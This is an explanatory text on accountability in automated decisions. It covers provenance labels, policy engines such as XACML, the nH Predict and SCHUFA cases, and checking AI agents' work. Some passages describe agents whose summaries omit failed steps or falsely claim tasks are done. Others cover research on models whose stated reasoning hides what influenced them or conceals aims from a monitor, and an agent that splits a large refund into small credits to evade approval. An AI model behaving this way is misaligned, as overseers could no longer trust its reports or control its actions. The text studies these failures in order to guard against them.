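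The labels describe where an entry came from and do not guarantee that it is true. Horizon's log of the four transfers, for example, would have been labelled "observed". The right label also depends on whose record it is, since a deposit observed by the bank is "reported" in the agency's record. The labels are mainly useful for preventing an entry from being treated as more certain when it is passed on. An inferred figure should stay labelled "inferred" until someone finds independent evidence for it, and a failure to answer a letter does not count as such evidence.

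A label identifies the kind of entry, but a forum may need the entry's whole history. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a general model for such histories, in 2013. PROV has three basic elements. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file or a figure. An *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, organisation or piece of software.

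PROV connects these with a small set of relations. For the woman in the Robodebt example, the entity "A$1,000 in the first fortnight of March" derives from the entity "A$26,000 for the year". The activity "averaging" used the annual total and generated the fortnightly figure. The employer is the agent responsible for the annual total, and the department's program is the agent that carried out the averaging on the department's behalf. An auditor who follows these links backwards from the debt reaches the averaging step and can ask what justified it.

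PROV allows software to be an "agent" that bears "responsibility" in the sense of having carried out an activity, but software cannot answer to a forum. The relation "acted on behalf of" therefore matters most for accountability, because it links the program to an organisation that can. PROV also has no built-in place for an error rate or a reason, so the agency would have to add the 27 per cent itself. Someone also has to record the assumptions behind a calculation as well as its inputs. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the two Australian agencies document both when they design measures of this kind, and that government make the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

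### An AI agent's account of its own work

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually writes a summary of what it did, such as which folders it searched, which tests it ran and that it found nothing unusual. The summary is easy to mislabel because it reads like a log, but the model generated it in the same way as any other text. It belongs under "reported", and the person who relies on it should check it.

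An agent's summary of its work can be checked against a log because agents act through tools, such as a file search or a database query. The software that runs a tool can record each request, its time and the result. Someone can then look for the log entry that matches each statement in the summary. If the agent wrote that all tests passed, the log should contain a test run with no failures.

That procedure catches false statements but can miss omissions. For example, the benefits agency's agent might write "I found no evidence that the deposit was a loan repayment" when the log shows that it tried to open the claimant's correspondence and got an error because the folder was missing. The sentence is literally true, but an officer will probably assume that the agent searched the correspondence. To catch this, the checker must also start from the log and see whether the summary mentions every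 failed or abandoned step.

The log can show that a search ran but not that the agent chose sensible search terms, and it omits anything the agent did outside the recorded tools. Brandes draws on work by Zhao and colleagues showing that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing. The same problem arises when an agent can edit its own log, so software that the agent does not control should write it.

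## Recommendations from models and agents

An officer who knows that a claimant's score is 0.81 still has to choose what to do about it. A recommendation proposes that choice. Unlike a score, it requires a set of options, such as suspending the benefit, writing to the claimant or taking no action, and a ranking of those options, which depends on a view of how harmful each mistake would be. Most software also attaches a default, the option that takes effect if the officer clicks "continue" or does nothing. Somebody chooses the options, the ranking and the default, often while writing a prompt or laying out a screen.

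### One score, three recommendations

Suppose the 0.81 score for undeclared income in the invented benefits case is an accurate probability, so the claimant has a 0.19 chance of being honest. Suppose also that the agency rates the harm of each outcome on a single scale.

| Action | Harm if she is honest | Harm if the income was undeclared | Expected harm at 0.81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the benefit | 100 | 0 | 19.0 |
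| Ask the claimant | 2 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 40 | 32.4 |

The last column is 0.19 times the first harm plus 0.81 times the second. On these figures, asking the claimant is the best action. Suspension would be the best action if the agency rated the harm of suspending an honest person below about 45 instead of at 100. At a rating of 20, for example, the expected harm of suspension would be 3.8. Doing nothing would be best if the income hardly affected her entitlement. If missing it did a harm of only 2, inaction would have an expected harm of 1.6, which is less than the cost of sending the letter.

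The agent's recommendation depends as much on the list of options as on the ratings. If a designer gives the agent only two actions, "suspend" and "close the case", the agent will recommend suspension under the ratings in the table, even though the agency considers wrongful suspension the worst outcome. The recommendation would not show that a better option was missing.

Few agencies write such figures down, and many would find it distasteful to put a number on a missed rent payment. But an agency that acts on recommendations has accepted some ranking of these harms. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language-model applications, recommends recording why an organisation chose its threshold for flagging unsupported answers. The options and the ranking of harms behind a recommendation need the same kind of record.

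### Screening out and defaults

A recommendation is meant to leave the choice with a person, but that person can choose only among the cases they are shown. Suppose a recruiter receives 1,000 applications and a ranking tool displays the 50 it ranks highest. The recruiter reads those carefully and disagrees with the tool about 25 of them. The override rate is 50 per cent of the applications displayed, which suggests a sceptical reviewer, but only 2.5 per cent of all applications. Nobody looked at the other 950, so the tool's ranking alone determined the outcome for those applicants.

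The employer can estimate how many suitable applicants it is missing by having a recruiter read a random sample of the rejected applications. If the recruiter reads 95 of the 950 and would have interviewed six, then about 60 of the 950 probably deserved an interview. A sample that small leaves a wide margin, from roughly 25 to 125.

Defaults also affect decisions on the cases that people do see. Suppose the benefits officer has an hour to deal with 60 recommendations to suspend. Approving one takes 40 seconds, so approving them all takes 40 minutes. Refusing one takes 15 minutes, because the officer has to write a justification and call a supervisor. The officer therefore has time to refuse only one suspension, despite having the power to refuse them all. If only 27 per cent of the flags are correct, as in the earlier example of 10,000 claims, about 44 of the 60 claimants are honest.

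The agency could instead make suspending a payment take more work than sending a letter, by requiring a written reason for each suspension and letting officers send a letter with one click. That would slow the agency down in cases of real fraud, and whether the delay is worth it again depends on the harms in the table. A default that takes effect when nobody responds is harder to defend. If the software suspends a payment after five days unless someone objects, an officer on holiday has in effect approved the suspension. Robodebt applied this kind of default to recipients, who received a debt if they failed to answer a letter.

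### nH Predict and the 1 per cent target

An employer can also judge its staff by how closely they follow the software. The best-known example concerns nursing-home care in the United States. Older Americans can receive their public health insurance, Medicare, through private plans called Medicare Advantage. UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, sells such plans, and its subsidiary naviHealth manages members' care after they leave hospital.

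naviHealth uses nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay in a nursing home. The tool compares the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients, then produces an expected length of stay and a discharge date. This forecast describes what usually happens to similar patients and does not establish how much care this patient needs. If insurers cut some of the earlier stays short, the forecast will reflect those cuts.

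In November 2023 Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported that naviHealth had turned the forecast into a target. They drew on internal communications and interviews with people including five former employees. The Association of Health Care Journalists summarised their work in *STAT’s “Denied by AI” series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Case managers first had to keep stays within 3 per cent of the projected days, and naviHealth later narrowed this to 1 per cent. It also told care coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the projected date. When staff argued that a patient needed longer, the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. According to the series' entry on the Online Journalism Awards page *Denied by AI*, staff who departed from the projections risked losing their jobs.

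The same entry describes the 1 per cent figure as an overall target, which would let some patients stay longer than projected. Suppose that naviHealth projects a 20-day stay for each of 1,000 patients, or 20,000 days in total. A margin of 1 per cent is 200 days, enough to give 20 patients ten extra days each. The earlier margin of 3 per cent would have covered 60 such patients. Once the margin is used up, staff can extend one stay only by shortening another, regardless of what the two patients' doctors think.

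UnitedHealth disputes that nH Predict decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only physicians, called medical directors, can deny coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They use the tool to plan for a patient's return home and to help set the dates when they review whether the stay should continue. According to the memorandum, the coordinators use their own clinical judgement and remain responsible for those dates.

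Even on that account, the tool has some influence on when a patient's coverage is reviewed. A coordinator who reviews a file on day 17 may refer it to a physician, who may end coverage then. If the review had been on day 25, the patient would have had eight more days of care before anyone considered ending coverage. The physician may judge every file honestly and still see it on a date that the forecast suggested. Separately, STAT reported that physicians also deferred to the forecast, which UnitedHealth denies.

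Statistics on denials do not show how much the nH Predict tool affected UnitedHealth's decisions. According to an article submitted to the North Dakota Legislature (2025), a United States Senate investigation found that the insurer's denial rate for care after hospital rose from 8.7 per cent in 2019 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The rate for nursing homes rose ninefold. These figures cover requests for approval before care begins, whereas STAT's reporting on targets concerned how long patients stayed once admitted. UnitedHealth also maintains that it never used nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, whose denials the overall figure may include. The rise coincided with the arrival of naviHealth, which brought new staff and procedures as well as the tool.

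Many posts about the case mention a "90 per cent error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* explains that the number comes from the plaintiffs' complaint. The plaintiffs allege that about 90 per cent of appeals against these denials succeeded, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals are a serious warning, but the other 99,800 denials would not have been reviewed on appeal. People with strong cases are also probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent, though it could still be unacceptable.

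The plaintiffs are patients and the families of patients who have died. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The suit began in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Judge John Tunheim ruled in February 2025 that federal law barred most of the claims but that two could proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (The Minnesota Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025).

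Those claims survived because UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The dispute is therefore over whether a person or a forecast determined that care would end. A magistrate judge expressly left that question for later in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March. She ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's purpose, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and about how naviHealth evaluated and paid its coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth need not disclose the source code or the underlying data. The evidence about staff evaluation may matter more, since a physician whose employer penalises disagreement is less free to use the authority described in the plan documents.

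No court has yet decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise, and the judge has not certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other members. UnitedHealth denied liability and opposed certification in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the certification motion and a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027. On 1 September the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs another month to name their experts and asked both sides to propose new dates (*Scheduling Order*, 2026), so the later steps may be delayed. In a similar suit against Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, the arguments over certification are scheduled to run into April 2027 (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

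### SCHUFA: when a credit score is itself a decision

A company can sell classifications and say that its customers make the decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, took that position before the EU's highest court. It compares a person with others who have similar characteristics, calculates a score for the probability that the person will repay a loan, and supplies the score to lenders.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene. OQ went to the administrative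 court in Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union divided this provision into three conditions and found that all of them were met.

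Article 22 of the GDPR first requires a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA's scoring was automated. Third, it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The judges relied here on the Wiesbaden court's findings that lenders "draw strongly" on the score and that an insufficient score leads to refusal in almost all cases. They held that producing a score that plays such a determining role is itself a decision under Article 22.

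The judges also considered what would follow if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions of this kind. SCHUFA would not have to supply this information, because it would not have made a decision. The lender might have to supply it but generally could not, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. Applicants could therefore be left without an explanation, which the judges called a gap in legal protection. They wanted an interpretation that closed it.

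The GDPR therefore prohibits SCHUFA's scoring unless it is necessary for a contract, authorised by national or EU law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law validly authorised the scoring, because the statute regulated the use of scores and not their creation.

In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Nathan Genicot welcomed the result but pointed out that it makes SCHUFA's legal duties depend on how others use its scores. OQ's score of 85.96 per cent is a decision if a bank refuses everyone below a cut-off, but not if the bank treats it as one factor among many. Some of SCHUFA's duties also arise before it knows how a score will be used. It must inform people about automated decisions when it processes their data, but employers and insurers may later use the same score in ways it did not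 foresee. Genicot suggested treating every credit score as a decision, and cited an American statute that gives consumers a right to their scores and the key factors behind them, regardless of how the scores are used.

It is also hard to prove that a bank relies on the score. A bank might refuse nearly everyone with a low score because it follows the score, or because its own examination of their finances leads to the same conclusion. The refusal rate would be the same in both cases, so a court would need to know what else the bank looked at and whether applicants with low scores but strong finances ever received a loan. SCHUFA and OQ may both lack that information, since the bank holds it.

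Even with these difficulties, the judgment was better for the applicant than the alternative SCHUFA proposed. A rule based only on who signed the refusal would have let companies avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Under the judgment, records can still distinguish a classification from a decision, so SCHUFA can answer for how it produced the score and the lender for choosing to rely on it.

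Later rulings have extended the judgment. On 21 December 2023 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the test to a program that estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work. It overturned a ruling in the program's favour because the lower court had not established how far the estimates determined what employment counsellors did. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. SCHUFA had given OQ no such explanation. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which must then weigh the competing interests.

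### Agents that do every step in one text

SCHUFA and its lenders were at least separate organisations, and SCHUFA gave the lenders a score that someone could later find. An AI agent may leave no such trace, because it can search the claimant's records, judge what they mean, read the agency's rule and propose an action in one run. In the invented case, its report to the officer might read: "The claimant has 2,400 in undeclared income. This exceeds the 2,000 limit, so her benefit must be suspended."

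The two sentences contain three errors that a quick reader will miss. "Has" presents a score of 0.81 as a fact. "Limit" suggests that no one may receive more than 2,000, but the rule only sets the amount above which suspension becomes possible. "Must" turns a permission that requires an officer's approval into an obligation, so an officer who believes the report will think there is nothing to decide.

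Dividing the work would help the agency more than better wording would. One program retrieves the bank entry and records where it came from. A tested model produces the score, with its known error rate. Ordinary software applies the written rule and returns "suspension permitted with approval". The agent then proposes an action from an agency-approved list, which includes asking the claimant. The officer sees each result in its own field. If the officer later disagrees, the record will show whether the objection is to the score, the rule or the proposal.

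Separate fields achieve little if one model fills them all in at the end. An agent that has already selected suspension can write a classification to match it, and the form will still look orderly. The system should therefore fix the score and the result of the rule before the agent proposes anything, and the agent should not be able to change them. Agents are good at revisiting an earlier step in light of a new document, but a fixed sequence makes this harder. The agency can let the agent request a new score, provided that the system keeps the old one and records what prompted the request.

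Dividing the work also leaves the agent with discretion over which facts to gather. It may stop searching once it has found enough to justify a suspension and never open the letter in which the claimant mentioned a loan. Requiring the agent to complete a list of searches before making a proposal would reduce this risk, but only for the kinds of evidence that the people who wrote the list thought of.

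This division also makes it easier to say who should answer for a mistake. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish the providers who supply a model, the integrators who build prompts and tools around it, the deployers who set policy and place it in a workflow, and the overseers. If the list of options omitted the letter, the fault lies with whoever wrote or approved the list, often an integrator or the deployer. If the agent chose suspension although the letter was available, the forum has to examine the agent's objective, prompt and model.

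### Reasons that may not be the cause

Agents usually give reasons for their proposals, and officers understandably rely on those reasons. Researchers call a stated reason *faithful* if it reflects what led the model to its answer, and a reason can be sensible, and even true, without being faithful.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that write out their reasoning before answering disclose what influenced their answers. They asked each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark attributed to an expert. Where the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the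 models gave other grounds for their answers.

Models also give unfaithful reasons when no hints have been planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The rate of such rationalising was 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. An agency can't assume that either rate applies to the model it uses, and would have to test that model on the kinds of cases the agency handles.

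Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to reach the answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models had difficulty hiding their aims from a monitor when a task was too hard to solve without written reasoning. Proposing to suspend a benefit probably does not require such reasoning, because a model can choose among three actions immediately and write the reasons afterwards.

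The practical danger is that something can influence the agent's proposal without the officer knowing. Suppose the claimant's file contains an old note from a colleague calling her "difficult". The agent might propose suspension because of the note but cite only the deposit. The agency can test for this by rerunning the case with the note removed, or with the deposit reduced to 200. If removing the note changes the proposal, the note had an effect. If the agent still proposes suspension over a deposit of 200, its stated reason cannot be the whole explanation. Models can give different answers to the same input, so the agency would need to run each version several times.

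People also rationalise, and an officer may misjudge what led to a decision. An unfaithful reason can still justify a recommendation. If the cited deposit justifies suspension, the officer may check it and adopt that ground, whatever influenced the agent's proposal. The hidden influence matters more across many cases. Suppose the agent proposes suspension more often for claimants whom colleagues' notes describe as difficult. Each proposal may cite a genuine deposit, and each officer may find the reason adequate. The pattern would appear only if someone compared those claimants with others who had similar deposits but no such note.

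## Policy determinations: applying a written rule

The benefits agency must still establish whether its rules allow a suspension, whatever led the agent to propose it. An official can check this in a manual, or a policy engine can check it in a fraction of a second. A policy engine is a program that compares stated inputs with rules stored apart from the rest of the software. Storing the rules separately lets the agency change a threshold without rewriting its payment system, and lets an outsider read the threshold without reading that system's code.

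### The parts of a policy engine

The standards body OASIS publishes a widely cited design for such engines. OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines a language for access rules, such as who may open a medical record, but its division of labour also suits rules about payments. It has four main parts:

- At the *policy administration point*, people write the rules and release them for use.
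- The *policy enforcement point* guards the action. It receives each request and later carries it out or blocks it.
- The *policy decision point* evaluates the rules and computes the result.
- The *policy information point* supplies the facts that the rules mention.

In the benefits agency, the legal team writes the suspension rule. When the agent requests a suspension, the payment system, acting as the enforcement point, holds the request and forwards it to the decision point. The decision point finds the rules that cover suspensions, gets the claimant's details from the agency's databases and returns a result. The payment system then stops the payment or lets it continue. Different teams usually run these parts, so the agency can trace a wrongful suspension to a badly written rule, a false input, a faulty calculation or a payment system that failed to apply the result.

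XACML allows four results: *permit*, *deny*, *not applicable* (no rule covers the request) and *indeterminate* (the engine could not reach an answer, for example because an input was missing). The standard does not define how the basic enforcement point responds to the last two, so the agency has to choose. A "deny-biased" enforcement point blocks every request that does not receive a permit, and a "permit-biased" one allows every request that does not receive a deny.

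The effect of blocking by default depends on how the agency phrases the request, so it is not always the cautious choice. When a database fails, a deny-biased payment system keeps paying the claimant if the request is "suspend this benefit", but leaves her without money if the request is "pay this month's benefit".

Rules can also conflict, and a *combining algorithm* determines which one prevails. Under deny-overrides, a single deny outweighs any number of permits, while permit-overrides does the reverse.

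A rule can attach an *obligation* to its result, such as "requires an officer's approval". An enforcement point that cannot understand or carry out the obligation must block the action even if the rule permits it. XACML does not define specific obligations, so the rule's authors and the payment system's builders have to agree on what "approval" means. If the builders implement approval as a click, clicking is enough to meet the obligation. OASIS's September 2024 draft of version 4.0 simplifies the language but keeps the same parts, results and idea of obligations.

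### Running the agency's rule

Suppose the agency's policy also protects claimants who are in hospital. In plain pseudocode, it might look like this:

```
POLICY suspension, version 7
Combine rules by deny-overrides

RULE 1: PERMIT suspension
  if undeclared_income > 2000
  obligation: an officer approves before the payment stops

RULE 2: DENY suspension
  if in_hospital = yes
```

The engine evaluates each rule separately and then combines the results.

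| Inputs | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared income 2,400; not in hospital | Permit | Not applicable | Permit, with an officer's approval |
| Undeclared income 2,400; in hospital | Permit | Deny | Deny |
| Undeclared income 1,600; not in hospital | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Undeclared income 2,400; hospital status missing | Permit | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

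The top row is the claimant's case. The engine returns a permit, the officer approves, and the payment stops.

The bottom row holds only if the rule's author marked hospital status as compulsory. By default, XACML treats a missing input as an empty list, so a test for whether anything on the list equals "yes" returns false. Rule 2 then does not apply, the combined result is a permit, and a patient can lose her benefit because a hospital database was offline. OASIS warns about this kind of rule with the example of a policy that gives access to anyone who is not a credit risk, which also lets in people whose credit status is unknown.

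### A correct verdict on a false premise

The permit in the claimant's case follows from the inputs, since 2,400 is more than 2,000. But "undeclared_income" combines an amount from the bank with the label "undeclared", which comes from a model that scored the deposit at 0.81. Someone configured the agency's software to report a deposit as undeclared income whenever the score passed a threshold, which removed the uncertainty before the rule was applied. The deposit was a friend's loan repayment, so the true figure was zero, and the same rule would then have returned "not applicable".

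Rerunning the engine would not reveal the mistake, because the same inputs produce the same permit every time. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, only 27 per cent of flags were correct, so if the engine permits suspension on each flag, about 73 of every 100 permits will be based on an incorrect flag. An auditor who checked only that every suspension had a permit would find nothing wrong.

The agency can repair this by labelling each input as observed, reported or inferred, and by writing rules that accept only certain sources. XACML supports such a restriction, because an input can carry the name of its issuer and a rule can require a particular issuer. If a rule names no issuer, an input from any source will do, including a model. The agency could rewrite its policy as follows:

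```
POLICY suspension, version 8
Combine rules by deny-overrides

RULE 1: PERMIT suspension
  if deposit > 2000            [reported by the bank]
  and deposit_is_income = yes  [reported by claimant, payer or employer]
  and declared = no            [observed in the agency's claims file]
  obligation: an officer approves before the payment stops

RULE 2: DENY suspension
  if in_hospital = yes         [compulsory input]

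RULE 3: PERMIT letter of inquiry
  if model_flag = yes          [inferred by the model]
```

Nobody has reported that the claimant's deposit is income, so Rule 1 does not permit suspension, and a deny-biased payment system does not suspend her benefit. Rule 3 permits a letter. She replies that the deposit was a friend repaying a loan, and the agency can check this with the friend.

Version 8 requires a named source other than the model, so a missing label blocks the suspension. Denying suspension whenever an input is labelled "inferred" would look simpler, but it would be less safe because an input that had lost its label would pass.

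The ban on acting from inferred inputs alone should depend on how far the agency can undo the action. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes that organisations classify each action as fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible when they write the policy, and require explicit authorisation for irreversible actions. Suspending a benefit is at best partly reversible. Holding a suspicious transfer for an hour does much less lasting harm, so a bank could reasonably do it on a score alone.

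Under this repair, some people committing fraud will keep receiving money while the agency makes inquiries, and the agency will need another way to get evidence when a claimant ignores the letter, such as asking an employer. The repair also depends on officers applying the labels correctly. If they start confirming flags as "reported" without contacting anyone, Rule 1 will be applied to the model's guesses as if they were reported information.

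### What "in line with policy" can mean

An agency that defends a suspension as "in line with policy" could be making any of three claims:

- *The rule permits it.* Given these inputs, this version of the rule returns a permit. Anyone with the rule and the inputs can check this by running the engine again.
- *The agency applied the rule rightly.* The version was in force, it covered this kind of case, and the inputs were true. Checking this requires evidence from outside the engine.
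- *The action was right.* Suspension was a justified choice among the available actions, and the rule behind it was lawful and fair. People have to argue about this one.

Under version 7, only the claim about permission is true in the claimant's case. If the deposit had instead been wages she had concealed, the agency would have applied its rule correctly. Suspension could still have been the wrong action if she was about to give birth and the agency could recover the money from later payments.

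The rule itself may also be indefensible. Britain's Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, counts the earnings a claimant receives in each monthly assessment period. Danielle Johnson's employer paid her early when payday fell on a weekend, so one period could include two salaries and the next none, which made her benefit fluctuate. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that the government had read its regulations correctly but had acted irrationally by not making an exception for such cases.

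Some wrongs are visible only across many cases. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) describes lenders' systems that deduct points when they are unsure about an applicant. Suppose two equally creditworthy people would each score 70 before deductions. One loses 5 points, and the other loses 15 because of a short credit history. With a cut-off of 60, the system accepts the first and rejects the second. It treats everyone with the same final score alike, so it passes a consistency check on every application. If short histories are more common in one ethnic group, that group will still receive fewer loans. The paper, written by employees of the bank Santander, presents this as a mathematical counterexample with a simulation, not as a finding about real lending.

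### When code misstates the law

A policy engine applies code that someone wrote to represent the law, and that code can differ from the law. In Robodebt, the program consistently applied an averaging formula that the law did not allow.

Less obvious discrepancies arise whenever someone turns a legal text into conditions a computer can test. An Act may refer to "income" while the database has only "deposits", which include loans and gifts. "More than 2,000" may become "2,000 or more", and "in a calendar month" may become "in the last 30 days". Each substitution changes the outcome for some people, and the programmer who makes it may not realise that it is a legal choice.

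Code can also become wrong without anyone editing it. OASIS gives the example of a company that lets everyone in the engineering department except secretaries change its software. The department merges with another, whose secretaries have the title "administrative assistant". The rule still excludes only people with the title "secretary", so the new assistants can change the software.

*Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) measures how badly a written rule can fail outside the setting in which its author tested it. The rule is part of MATRIX, a program Salas built to control what an AI agent may treat as authoritative or finished, and it blocks a case if the file lacks a required type of policy document. On Salas's own test files, the rule forced a referral to someone else in all 12 runs with an incomplete file, although the language model never proposed one. It raised no false alarms in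 120 runs with complete files.

Salas then tried the same kind of rule on 30 files that separate AI sessions had written and reviewed without seeing the rule. It blocked all 30 files, 23 incomplete and seven complete, so it did not distinguish between them. A revised rule, tested on 40 files, still blocked 17 of the 20 complete ones. MATRIX had applied the rule exactly as written in every case, but the rule did not describe what reviewers meant by a complete file.

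To look for such errors, an agency can ask lawyers to work out sample cases by hand from the Act before they see the code, then compare their answers with the engine's. The samples should include awkward cases such as loans, irregular wages and amounts exactly at the threshold. The agency also needs to know which version of the policy produced each result. XACML lets each organisation decide whether an amended policy gets a new identifier, so the identifier "suspension policy" alone may not show which threshold applied in March.

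### Dividing the work between models and rules

Many of the inputs that rules need are in letters, notes and contracts that ordinary software cannot interpret. Several designs from 2026 therefore use a language model to read the documents and a fixed program to apply the rules.

Salas tested whether this helps an agent rely on the right authority, using five invented cases and 13 invented records, including drafts, expired waivers and policies from other fields. Salas ran each case three times. One system searched the records, chose an action and cited its grounds in a single step. It chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited a record that did not govern the case. For a proposal involving biometric data, it cited a research note that had no authority.

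MATRIX added a separate step in which the model judged which records applied before the program admitted them as grounds. There were no wrong citations when this step ran only on cases the model had marked as consequential. When it ran on every case, the model admitted an irrelevant exception in two of the 15 runs. Both versions chose the expected action every time. They used 21 and 26 model calls, compared with 15 for the simpler system, so the improvement may partly reflect extra computation.

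In another of Salas's tests, an agent claimed to have completed six tasks, but the evidence for one was missing. On its own, the agent accepted its claim and closed the case in all three runs, even after reviewing its plan. MATRIX checked the evidence and kept the case open. A benefits agency should likewise not accept an agent's statement that "the officer approved" as meeting the approval obligation. Its payment system should check for the actual approval. Salas wrote the cases, rules and expected answers, so the results show that the mechanism can work but not how often it would help a real agency.

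*Split the Labor* (Wu, 2026) examined how a program should combine a model's readings of several documents. Using a company's private data, Wu had a model work out from the attached documents why each closed case had ended as it did. When the model read all the documents in one prompt, 64.5 per cent of the reasons it named were correct (a precision of 0.645). When it read each document separately, with earlier documents as context, and a fixed rule combined the readings, precision rose to 0.824, but the share of true reasons it found fell from 0.607 to 0.459. Wu's recommended version, which falls back on common reasons when the evidence is thin, tied with the single prompt at 0.614 on a measure that balances precision against the share of true reasons found. There were only 33 test cases, too few to establish that any version was better.

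Wu's mathematical result is more useful to people who write rules. Suppose a policy permits an investigation when at least two automated checks raise an alarm. Suppose also that 20 per cent of claims are fraudulent, and that each check independently raises an alarm on 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and 20 per cent of honest ones. The policy permits an investigation whether two of three checks raise an alarm or two of six do. The probability of fraud is about 39 per cent in the first case but only about 0.1 per cent in the second, because four checks raised no alarm.

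An agency that buys three more checks makes its rule much looser without changing its wording, a problem Wu calls *count-scale drift*. To prevent this, the program should count each cleared check as evidence of honesty, weight every check by its measured reliability, and apply the threshold to the resulting probability. A check that never ran should not count as evidence for or against honesty. Wu derived this method but did not deploy it, and the system in the experiment used weights that its designers had set by hand.

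A rule can also fail when an agent reaches a forbidden result through permitted steps. Tallam gives the example of a customer-service agent that needs approval for large refunds and issues a series of small credits instead. An engine that examines each request separately would permit every credit. Tallam's architecture addresses this by attaching the approval requirement to the power to pay out money, whatever the transaction is called, and by tracking what the agent has already done.

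The architecture extends XACML's separation of deciding from enforcing. One layer of control, or "plane", evaluates the agent's plan against policy, and four others enforce the result in the network, the login system, the machines and the data. Besides allowing or refusing an action, the policy engine can pause it, refer it to a person, reduce the agent's powers, rewrite the request, wait until a condition is met or reverse earlier steps. An agent can never hold more authority than the person or agent that delegated the task.

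In Tallam's tests, which used simulated agents and enforcement systems, the engine computed the correct powers, as Tallam defines them, for all 5,000 randomly generated chains of delegation. Decisions took about 5 to 15 microseconds on average. The tests show that such checks can be fast and consistent, but nobody has yet tested the full architecture with a working agent. By design, the architecture does not address poor proposals that fall within the agent's authority.

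### When an official must be willing to depart from the rule

A decision that correctly applies a well-written rule to true facts may still be unlawful. When Parliament provides that an official "may" do something, courts in England and many other common-law countries expect the official to consider each case. An official who treats a policy as settling every case in advance *fetters* their discretion, and a court can quash the decision.

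The leading English case is *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970). The Board had discretion to give grants for new industrial equipment, and it refused them for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. An authority that handles many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, provided it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. Parliament gives officials discretion partly because it cannot foresee every case, and an official who never considers exceptions defeats that purpose.

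A policy engine can lawfully sort such cases, but there must be a way to refer them to someone who can depart from its result. An approval obligation does not provide this if managers tell officers to suspend every claimant the engine allows them to suspend. The officers are then treating the Act's "may" as "must", even though an officer's name appears on every case.

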